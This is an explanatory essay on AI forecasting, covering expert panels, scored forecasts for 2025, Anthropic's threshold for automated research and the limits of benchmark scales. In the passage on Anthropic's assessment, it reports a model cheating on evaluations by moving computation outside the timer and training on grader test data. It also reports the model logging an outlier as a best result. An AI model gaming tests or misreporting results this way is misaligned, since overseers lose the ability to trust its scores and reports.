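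Panellists usually give a central estimate, a range and their reasons, and the institute mostly reports the median. In the spring of 2026, the median expert gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065, assuming it arrives before 2100.

A median can hide wide disagreement. A quarter of the experts gave a probability of at least 81% that by 2040 AI will help solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Another quarter gave 30% or less. The split doesn't follow professions. When the institute compared its four kinds of expert with one another, 32 of 408 comparisons were statistically significant, and about 20 would be expected from chance alone. Economists were not noticeably more sceptical than people in the industry, though only about a quarter of the industry panellists worked for a leading AI company.

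In Wave 8, in April and May 2026, the institute repeated a question from the previous summer about AI's effect on society by 2040. Panellists used a scale on which level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. Because the same people answered both times, the institute can say that opinion changed, though only modestly, during nine months of rapid technical progress.

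### The dispute over LEAP's three scenarios

One of LEAP's first questions described "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. It can also write literature reviews at the level of a capable PhD student and book a family holiday, and some homes have robots that can load a dishwasher. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer.

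The institute asked panellists what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the general level of progress. The average answers were 23% for rapid and 28% for slow, which leaves about half for moderate. In its report and its public announcement, the institute wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario, although it had not asked panellists how likely each scenario was.

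*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, a forum post from November 2025, objected first to the choice of scenarios. Its writer regarded even the slow scenario as close to AGI. The survey had no option for stagnation, so the label "slow" could lead respondents to treat large advances as the minimum. The writer later added that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus, who tend to expect fast progress, did not expect comparable household robots until mid-2032.

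A second objection, added a week later, was that a share of votes is not a probability. Suppose one panellist is sure that progress will be moderate but expects a quarter of the judges to call it rapid. Another thinks there is a one-in-four chance of rapid progress, and that every judge will recognise it if it comes. Both would answer 25%, although the first gives the rapid scenario no chance of winning the vote. The expected vote share equals the probability only if the judges will be nearly unanimous, which is unlikely because the scenario descriptions are so long and mixed.

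One of the LEAP report's authors replied in a personal capacity that panellists had been told to choose the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened. The author said that more scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers worse, and that asking about a future vote let the institute reward accurate answers to a question with no objective outcome. The author defended treating the results as probabilities but agreed that the report should have included the words "best matching".

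The institute went further and, by 2 December 2025, had rewritten the passage to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Another forum writer, titotal, had helped to persuade it. The critic was right about the vote shares, and the institute made the correction less than two weeks after the critic raised the point. The AGI question in Wave 8 avoids the problem by asking for the probability that a majority of the panel will agree.

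The complaint about the slow scenario is harder to settle. Only a second version of the question, with a lower minimum, could show how much the choice of scenarios affected the answers. Question design can have large effects. The critic cited an earlier survey by the institute in which people put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 5% when they answered in percentages, and at 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds after seeing examples of rare events. The LEAP author replied that this problem was specific to measuring very small probabilities, which is a fair distinction, and that the institute was testing its own wording within LEAP.

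In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment complained that the institute's blog post on Wave 5 made superforecasters sound more impressed by AI forecasting than the full report did. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest here. Still, its complaint is a reason to look up the exact question behind a LEAP result before quoting the headline.

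### Forecasts for 2025 and how they turned out

The best-documented set of scored forecasts comes from a survey that AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran around the end of 2024. It asked 421 people to predict the state of AI a year later. Most respondents were early in their careers. As a group they expected rapid progress, and half thought high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive by 2030. The questions reflected the view of the future in *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which automated AI research makes capabilities surge. Epoch AI published the results in collaboration with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

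| Question, for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 too low |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 points too low |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 points too high |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 points too low |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low |
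| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 47% too low |
| Americans naming technology as the top US problem | 2% | 0.625% | 1.4 points too high |

The first two forecasts were very accurate. The best FrontierMath score was 2% when the survey opened and rose to 24% when OpenAI announced o3, so a forecast of little change would have been far too low. The RE-Bench result is slightly less certain, because the final score came from a model tested on five of the seven tasks, and other leading models might have scored higher.

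The forecasters' error on Cybench looks larger when measured against the starting score of 35%. They expected a rise of 27 points, but scores rose by 47. Some had not extrapolated the existing trend, and others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might attract scrutiny. The forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because they knew that developers worked hard to raise them.

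AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise the official risk levels of its models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of an increase for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. (It dropped a fourth category, persuasion.) The Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting "yes" as 1. The three scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, for an average of 0.26. Answering 50% every time would have scored slightly better, at 0.25. These results provide no evidence that the forecasters had skill, though three questions are too few to show that they lacked it.

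The revenue forecast is the most surprising failure, because the forecasters expected faster AI progress than almost anyone and still underestimated how much customers would spend. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date, and a better one would have been about $6.4 billion. Forecasters who expected revenue to triple would have predicted about $19 billion from that corrected figure, but revenue grew almost fivefold.

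### Signs of underestimation on the expert panel

LEAP's questions about METR's time horizons make it possible to begin the same check on more senior experts. When Wave 8 opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview version of Claude Mythos, only about 18 minutes below the experts' median. Because the record can't fall, the public's median is already too low, and another substantial gain by the end of the year would make the other two too low as well.

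The experts' forecast implies that time horizons would double about every seven months. If they had doubled every four months, the rate that Ho and colleagues derived from their capability scores, they would have passed six hours by the end of the year.

The panel's longer forecasts imply a much sharper slowdown. The median expert expected an eight-hour horizon in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2028. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030 requires little more than one doubling in at least three years. Some panellists may have expected this because of, for example, limits on computing power, but the same pattern would appear if people updated their near-term forecasts to match the latest data and left their longer-term ones unchanged.

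The institute had already suspected that its experts were too cautious. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers Wave 4, which included a question on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro. In it, the institute concluded that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

### Disagreement that survived four months of discussion

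If experts and good forecasters disagree only because they have seen different evidence, discussion should bring their forecasts closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in 2022 with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Over four months, 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and half experts, forecast catastrophic risks and related questions, many about AI. They worked in teams and earned rewards both for accuracy and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

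Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports where they stood on AI at the end:

| Final median forecast | Superforecasters | All experts |
|---|---|---|
| Philosopher Nick Bostrom says AGI exists by 2030 | 1% | 3% |
| The same by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% |
| The same by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% |
| Date of an AI system that passes four set tests | 2060 | 2046 |

After months of argument, the groups were still 25 percentage points apart in their forecasts for 2050 and 14 years apart on the date. They disagreed on most subjects in the tournament, but most of all on AI. One reason, according to one team's notes, was that members who expected AGI soon were extrapolating from the impressive models of the previous year or two, while the others gave more weight to about 75 years of AI research and the optimistic predictions that had failed in that time. Both sides knew about both records but disagreed about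 which was the better guide, and more discussion of the facts would not necessarily resolve that.

The numbers come from small groups, with 12 to 15 experts on the AGI question, and they depend on definitions. In a follow-up survey, the median superforecaster gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, lower than the tournament's figure for 2050. The follow-up included many more superforecasters and defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labor or transform the world on a similar scale.

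Neither side can be shown to be right about AGI before 2030, the first of these dates, but opinion has moved since. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, the superforecasters' median date for AGI was 2047, three years earlier than the experts'. The comparison is rough because the people and the definition had changed, but it suggests that three and a half years of new AI models did more to close the gap than four months of debate.

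### From benchmarks to distant milestones

Good one-year forecasts of benchmark scores are weak evidence that the same people know when AGI will arrive. In the AI Digest results, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted faster benchmark gains than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Those who expected it later did slightly better, by a margin that could be chance. The year's outcomes therefore gave almost no evidence about which group was right about HLMI.

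Two people can agree on every benchmark forecast and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, who has expected AGI around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that it is several decades away. One of their main disagreements is over how much benchmark progress counts as progress towards AGI, and accurate score forecasts can't settle that. The AI Digest forecasters' errors on revenue and public concern also suggest that skill at predicting scores does not reliably carry over to predicting AI's effects in the world.

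*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that nobody can have a track record on AGI itself. It also describes a "moving horizon", a tendency for forecasters to put AGI 15 to 25 years away whenever they are asked, although the evidence for this comes from a small set of predictions. The AI Impacts surveys fit that pattern poorly, since the expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years to 18. But the 2024 answer is within the range, as is the LEAP experts' forecast of 2050.

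Researchers have also misjudged the order in which AI would gain abilities. The researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems. AI scores on FrontierMath rose from 2% to over 40% in about a year, which suggests that mathematics has since been one of the areas of fastest progress.

Disagreement about what AGI means makes distant forecasts even harder to compare. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers and described AGI more loosely than LEAP does, as a system that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years. This was a small poll run by the press, but LEAP's much stricter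 definition could explain the contrast with the 2050 forecast without any change in the technology since the spring.

Forecasts a few years ahead, on which informed groups already disagree, test judgement better than forecasts of next year's benchmark scores or the date of AGI. On LEAP's question about eight-hour tasks, for example, the median superforecaster expects the milestone in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2037, so an answer this decade would show that at least one group had been badly wrong. In LEAP's ninth wave, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the institute asked when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model, which tests judgement about politics as well as technology.

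## The case for developers' own judgement

Forecasting panels mostly judge AI from public information, but a developer's staff know more than that. Anthropic's staff, for example, began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model, and they used it for their own research and engineering.

Anthropic argues that its models are now very strong at the well-defined, checkable tasks that formal tests use. They remain weaker at managing a vague project for a week, understanding what the organisation needs, choosing which ideas to pursue and checking their own work. Few formal tests cover these skills, but people who give a model work every day see where it fails. Anthropic therefore gives their experience more weight than any test when it decides whether a model can automate research. It concedes that the basis for such a decision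 is hard to show to outsiders.

### What Anthropic has to decide

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July defines more precisely the two ways to reach the threshold for automated AI research. One is replacing all of the company's research staff at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.

The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. For this, Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities to improve at double the baseline rate, automation must plausibly be a substantial cause, and the trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues. The baseline is the higher of the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI.

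Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, a company normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, for a combined gain of 9×. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81×, so the company would need a gain of 81× in a single year, not 18×.

Anthropic chose this threshold because it worries about a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company regards a doubling as a possible early warning. It most fears a combined gain of between a thousand and ten billion times within a year.

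By the time the threshold is reached, Anthropic plans to have completed ambitious security projects and to be logging all critical AI development. It also plans to have at least one disinterested outside expert review its risk reports.

### How Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's April 2026 assessment began with its saturated research tasks. The three hardest thresholds in the suite corresponded to 40 hours of human work. Claude Mythos Preview passed two of them but scored 77.2% on writing a compiler, below the 90% threshold.

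It also found two new ways to cheat. On one task it moved the computation outside the timed part of the program, and on another it found the grader's test data and trained on them. Anthropic excluded these attempts, and people checked the top-scoring runs. Neither trick would have been visible from the scores alone, so even formal tests need some human judgement.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes the final determination, relied mainly on conversations with employees and on watching how research was going. The officer concluded that the model did not seem close to replacing research staff, especially senior ones. Anthropic also surveyed 18 staff and considered the results consistent with that view.

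To give outsiders some idea of what the officer had seen, Anthropic published three failures:

- A user asked for a tutorial on adapting software for a different kind of chip. The user caught four separate factual errors, and a requested "triple-check" found four more bugs, including a function that the model had invented. The model also reported that a training run had finished, because it had mistaken the target for the progress so far.
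- A user asked whether Anthropic's programming interface accepts two user messages in a row. The model said yes and invented a reason for some related code, then said no and cited outdated documentation from memory. When the user told it to run a test, the test showed that the first answer had been right.
- After finishing a speed optimisation, the model ran about 160 more experiments. Most of them repeated identical code in the hope of a lucky measurement, and it recorded one outlier as a new best result.

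A competent researcher would be unlikely to make these mistakes so persistently. Anthropic says several full-time staff had been working on such problems for months, so it doubts that better instructions would solve them. But three examples can't show how often the model fails. Anthropic found them by searching internal complaints, with Claude's help, for representative cases that were easy to share.

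Outside testers gave the model an unpublished machine-learning problem, and it rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and implement those four. They also found that the model judged the quality of its ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. These results support the staff's description of the model, although Anthropic published them in its own system card and did not name the testers.

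Anthropic thought it unlikely that a model could greatly speed up research without being able to replace researchers. It argued that so much talent and computing power already go into improving AI that a narrow skill would have to be extraordinary to double the pace, and that staff would notice such a skill.

### Four reasons for not crediting AI

Anthropic's internal composite score, the AECI, had started rising faster. The recent slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on where Anthropic split the record. The company therefore could not use the score to rule out an AI-driven acceleration. It had to explain the cause, and it gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled the pace.

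| Anthropic's reason | What a reader can check | What rests on unpublished detail |
|---|---|---|
| Human research produced the gains | Nothing about the research itself | What the advances were and how much AI helped |
| Past gains reflect earlier models, not this one | The logic and the order of events | What those earlier models contributed |
| Staff productivity rose too little to double progress | Rough arithmetic | The survey answers and the formula linking productivity to progress |
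| Early reports of major AI contributions shrank on inspection | Nothing, because Anthropic describes no specific case | The original reports and the follow-ups |

The claim about human research is the most direct evidence but the hardest to check. Anthropic interviewed the people involved, who said the models of the time had not helped much. It withheld the details because they were commercially or scientifically sensitive, but gave external reviewers more information.

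The argument about timing correctly rules out Claude Mythos Preview as the cause of the acceleration that preceded it, but it doesn't rule out that Anthropic has reached the threshold, which applies to its models in general. If an earlier model had already doubled the pace of progress, Anthropic would have reached the threshold then, and a more capable successor would hardly change that.

Anthropic acknowledges that its follow-ups on early reports have a built-in bias. It investigated claims that AI had made a major contribution, so it could find exaggerations but not contributions that everyone had overlooked. In some cases, an apparent independent discovery turned out to be AI reliably carrying out a person's plan.

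Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the threshold, but held this view with less confidence than for any previous model.

### From productivity to progress

The productivity argument is the only one of the four that a reader can partly reconstruct. Technical staff estimated how much more productive Claude Mythos Preview made them compared with using no AI. Their answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4×. Anthropic calculated that this gain would speed up overall progress by less than 2×, and that reaching 2× would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger.

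Anthropic did not publish its formula. A common simple choice, used here as a reconstruction, is

progress multiplier = (productivity multiplier)^β

The exponent β measures how strongly progress responds to researchers' output. If doubling the rate of progress takes a productivity gain of about 40×, then 40^β = 2, so β = ln 2 / ln 40, or about 0.19. A 4× gain in productivity then speeds up progress by a factor of 4^0.19, or about 1.3.

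The result depends heavily on the exponent:

| β | Progress if productivity is 4× | Progress if productivity is 2× | Productivity needed for 2× progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.15× | 1.07× | about 1,000× |
| 0.19 | 1.30× | 1.14× | about 40× |
| 0.30 | 1.52× | 1.23× | about 10× |
| 0.50 | 2.00× | 1.41× | 4× |
| 0.70 | 2.64× | 1.62× | about 2.7× |

With an exponent of 0.5, the 4× gain that staff reported would double progress, so Anthropic's conclusion requires an exponent well below that. Anthropic has good reason to expect a low exponent, because researchers need large amounts of computing power to test promising ideas, and writing code faster doesn't give them more. But whether the right value is 0.2 or 0.5 is an empirical question, and Anthropic has not published the evidence behind its estimate. A single fixed exponent is also a simplification, since a shortage of computing power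 would matter more as researchers became faster.

The 4× figure may be too high. In a survey by METR (2026), the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. The table's 2× column shows how much lower the estimate would be at the top of that range.

Kwa (2026), who works at METR, estimated productivity from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming the new code was as good and concise as the old, he concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree, and in the discussion of Kwa's post one reader reported testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones at about the same rate. Even if Kwa is right, his estimate is compatible with Anthropic's finding, because doubling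 researchers' output would speed up progress by only about 1.14× at an exponent of 0.19.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reached much the same view as Anthropic from outside the company. He thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly.

### From "less confidence" to a threshold met

Later in 2026, Anthropic assessed more models and developed some new evidence. In June, Anthropic (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5 had not reached the threshold, since it was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. Saturated tests can still support such a comparison if the weaker model's scores are clearly lower. But the finding about Sonnet 5 is only as reliable as the earlier judgement about Mythos 5.

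The August Risk Report covered the period up to mid-July. In it, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less conviction, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs of R&D Acceleration* (2026) reports that the company thought AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

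The report also introduced CoBench, a test that partly made up for the saturated tasks. Anthropic took problems that its staff had already solved, removed those that Claude Mythos Preview could reliably diagnose, and asked models to find the root causes of the rest. Mowshowitz gives scores of 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5 and 62.8% for an unreleased model called Model 2. Anthropic thought that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. That threshold is also a judgement, and diagnosing a known problem is only part of research. Still, the company could use CoBench scores to see whether a model was getting close to replacing researchers.

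In September, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5.1 was well below the level of its human researchers and that the model's effect on the pace of research was in line with current trends. Three weeks later, it said that Claude Opus 5.5 was "far from substituting" for those researchers and that its measures did not show a *sustained* doubling caused by AI. This is a narrower claim than saying that no such acceleration had occurred.

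Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reports that the company now estimated progress to be 1.88 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. When it repeated the estimate 100 times, 32 results were 2× or higher. However, Anthropic found that using the model internally did not double the pace of its research. It also revised its earlier interpretation of its scores, and now thought a lasting change of slope fitted them better than a one-time jump.

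A day after the release, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, in an update to its S-1, the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public. It said it had based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, since one is about the observed effect of a particular model and the other is about expected progress. But the policy had covered both kinds of acceleration since July at the latest, so anyone who read only the finding on Claude Mythos 5.2 would have missed that the company as a whole had met its threshold.

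Mowshowitz argues that the current models had also met the threshold. He is right that an interval from 1.62 to 2.28 can't rule out a doubling. The interval measures the total speed-up rather than AI's share, but the policy only requires that AI is plausibly a substantial cause. However, about two-thirds of the repeated estimates were below 2×. His conclusion depends on whether Anthropic must show that the threshold has been crossed or that it hasn't.

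METR's October assessment also casts doubt on Anthropic's April calculation. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by about 1.9×, and possibly by as much as 3×. With Anthropic's implied exponent of 0.19, a 1.9× speed-up would require a productivity gain of about 30×. With the 4× gain reported in April, the same speed-up would require an exponent of about 0.46. METR was assessing a newer model, and productivity had probably risen since the spring, but unless it had risen enormously, either Anthropic's exponent was too low or METR's estimate was too high.

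### How much of the work AI leads

Anthropic also tries to measure automation directly. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it published an index of the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share was below 1% in February and 26% in August.

Anthropic says in the post that it used its own models to make the ratings. A model that overrates AI's role would make the share too high in both months, but this would not by itself explain such a steep rise unless the overrating also grew. The index is therefore better evidence that Claude's role grew quickly than that its true share was 26%.

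Even an accurate share would not measure how fast research was moving. Suppose the tasks Claude now leads used to take 26% of a project's working time, and Claude finished them instantly. If the other 74% took as long as before, the project would go 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35 times, as fast. The full effect could be larger because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller because Claude takes time and people have to supervise it.

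The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the research priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention.

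OpenAI's claim is about what its system can do, whereas Anthropic's index measures how much of the company's work Claude leads. A system could qualify as an intern but do little of a company's research, for example because checking its work took too long. Neither company's measure shows that AI has doubled the pace of progress, and in both cases the developer decides what counts as leading a project or succeeding at a task.

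### A judge with an interest in the verdict

The main objection to internal review is that the company has a stake in its own finding. If Anthropic finds that it has reached the threshold, it has to provide the safeguards it promised the public, and it may have to explain why it is still releasing models. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the company was worth almost $1 trillion and preparing to go public, so a great deal of money could depend on its releases.

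Anthropic also writes the rules. Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, the company would change the threshold or find another way to disregard it. He considers the current wording on automated research acceptable and thinks Anthropic's release decisions have mostly been good.

Developers can also have an incentive to give a high estimate. A company whose AI does its research may impress investors and customers, so OpenAI had reason to announce its intern and Anthropic to publish its index. A developer's interests could lead it to overstate automation in its publicity and understate it in a threshold determination, so correcting every internal estimate in the same direction would be too simple.

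Developers answer the objection partly by letting outsiders test their models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design as having tested the model before its release. Anthropic also described METR's findings on Claude Mythos 5.1 as consistent with its own. But METR (2026) found that the February risk report had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research.

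Anthropic has also published findings that do not obviously benefit it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Mowshowitz, often a severe critic of the company, credits it with revealing alarming information that it did not have to disclose. These disclosures are good evidence that its internal review is not just public relations, although a company can be candid about one risk and still give itself the benefit of the doubt on another.

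A company that assesses its own models has less room to bend a finding if it states in advance what result would change it. Anthropic has done this for the replacement of researchers, with a threshold of 85% on CoBench. For acceleration, its policy sets the threshold at 2× but doesn't specify how likely a doubling must be before Anthropic has to declare one, and in November the company's own estimate included values both below and above 2×.

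## The case against reading benchmark scores as capability

In November, Anthropic estimated that progress had become 1.88 times as fast by comparing a recent rate of improvement with an earlier one. This comparison makes sense only if a point gained later represents as much ability as a point gained earlier, and sceptics doubt that any current measure of AI meets that condition. They also doubt that benchmarks test the abilities people care about, and audits in 2026 found plain mistakes in many of the tests.

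### Scores that rank models without measuring the gaps

The claim that AI progress is speeding up compares the size of one step with the size of another, so it needs an interval scale, on which equal steps mean equal amounts. Degrees Celsius form such a scale. Finishing places in a race form only an ordinal scale. They give the order of the runners, but the second may be one second behind the first and a minute ahead of the third.

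Raw benchmark scores mostly rank models without measuring how much more capable one is than another. A rise from 60% to 70% adds as many correct answers as a rise from 80% to 90%, but the added questions may be easy in one case and very hard in the other, depending on the mix the test's writers chose. The level of a score also depends on which questions they chose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested the same model on 68 conjectures that nobody had settled by August 2026, and it scored 3%.

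Elo ratings, which began in chess, come closer to an interval scale. Some AI leaderboards use similar ratings to summarise people's votes between two models' answers. Every extra 100 points multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.8, wherever the two players are on the scale. But the odds of winning don't measure how much better one model's answers are. If one model's answers were slightly better than another's on every question, careful voters would prefer them almost every time, which would produce a huge gap in ratings. Hurried voters would often miss the difference, so the same two models would end up with a small gap.

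The ECI's intervals come from its equation, which turns the gap between a model's capability C and a benchmark's difficulty D into an expected score. An analyst could replace every C with 2^C and every D with 2^D, then rewrite the equation to match. The new version would predict the same score for every model on every benchmark, so no test result could favour one scale over the other.

Suppose the best model's capability rises by one unit a year on the original scale. The second column below shows its predicted score on a benchmark with difficulty 3 and slope 2, and the other columns show its capability on three scales.

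| Year | Predicted score | Original scale, C | Exponential scale, 2^C | Logarithmic scale, log₂ C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2% | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12% | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 2025 | 50% | 3 | 8 | 1.58 |
| 2026 | 88% | 4 | 16 | 2 |
| Latest gain ÷ previous gain | | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.7 |

If K is capability on the exponential scale, the rewritten equation for this benchmark is

expected score = 1 / (1 + (8/K)^2.9)

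and it gives 2% for K = 2 and 88% for K = 16, as before. So progress is steady, accelerating or slowing, depending on which column the analyst publishes. ECI points and METR's time horizons already differ in much this way.

### What is left of an acceleration claim

Some claims stay true under any rescaling that keeps the models in order. If freely downloadable models reach each ECI level a year after the leading ones, the lag is still a year when the scale is stretched, because both groups pass through the same levels. But a claim that progress at the frontier has accelerated depends on comparing the sizes of score gains. The leading models climbed from 130 to 140 in one period and from 150 to 160 in another, and a sceptic can always ask why those two steps should count as equal.

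The best reply is that a break in an established pattern shows up on every scale. If models followed a straight line for years and then rose above it, the exponential scale would show them following an exponential curve and then rising above that. On either scale, an analyst can say how many months ahead of the old pattern they are. Anthropic's policy measures acceleration in much this way, since it defines a doubling as two years' progress in one.

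This works well for a sharp break after a long steady record, but badly for a gradual speed-up. If yearly capability levels are 0, 1, 3 and 7, progress seems to accelerate, but adding 1 to each level and taking the base-2 logarithm gives 0, 1, 2 and 3, which is steady progress. The ECI record lies between these two cases, because some smooth curves predict it nearly as well as two straight lines.

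Changes in the tests could also cause a sharp break. Around 2024, test-makers introduced many benchmarks of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, just as developers began to release models trained to reason at length. If a composite score gives more weight to what a new kind of model does well, it will rise faster even if the model's other abilities don't improve any faster. METR's suite similarly joins a set of very short software tasks to a set of much longer ones, so the makeup of the tests could partly explain why the ECI and the time horizons both show an acceleration in 2024. WeirdML's steady trend is consistent with this explanation, but its record is too short to confirm it.

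The public record therefore supports the claim that recent models are well ahead of the pre-2024 trend. It gives much less support to any exact multiple, such as 1.9, because the multiple depends on the scale used.

### Whether the tests measure useful ability

Even a perfect interval scale could measure the wrong thing. Bean and colleagues looked for this problem in 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks. They began with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences up to 2024 and used a keyword search to narrow these to 2,189. A language model then screened out unsuitable papers, and 29 experts selected and coded the final set.

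| What the reviewers checked | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability to be tested | 78.2% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Scored at least some answers by exact match | 81.3% |
| Reported statistical uncertainty or tests | 16.0% |
| Compared results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Gave any evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

Nearly half of the definitions were of contested ideas, such as "harmlessness". Benchmark designers also often chose questions for convenience. Bean and colleagues cite a benchmark that borrows questions from AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. AIME's writers chose numbers that are easy to handle by hand, so a good score doesn't show that a model can work with large ones.

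The review gives obscure benchmarks the same weight as famous ones and covers no tests published since 2024. The coding also involved judgement, and when two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). But the larger gaps are too wide for this disagreement to explain. If a test-maker reports no uncertainty and makes no comparison with realistic work, readers have to take it on trust that the score reflects ability.

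Researchers can check part of that link from the scores themselves. Scores on two tests of the same ability should correlate more closely with each other than with scores on tests of other abilities, and *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts this check to 56 AI benchmarks. The check is hard for AI benchmarks to pass because models that do well on one kind of test tend to do well on all of them. A high score on a "reasoning" test may therefore reflect little beyond general strength.

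A more direct approach is to ask the people who would use the work. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified gives a model 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, and a program runs hidden tests on each proposed fix. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 fixes by five AI models. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed code change.) The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each fix.

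Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 human fixes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these. METR divided every approval rate by 68%, which turns a model's raw rate of 34% into 50%. After this adjustment, approval rates were still about 24 percentage points below the automatic scores, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests. They rejected some fixes for style and others because they broke other code or did not solve the problem.

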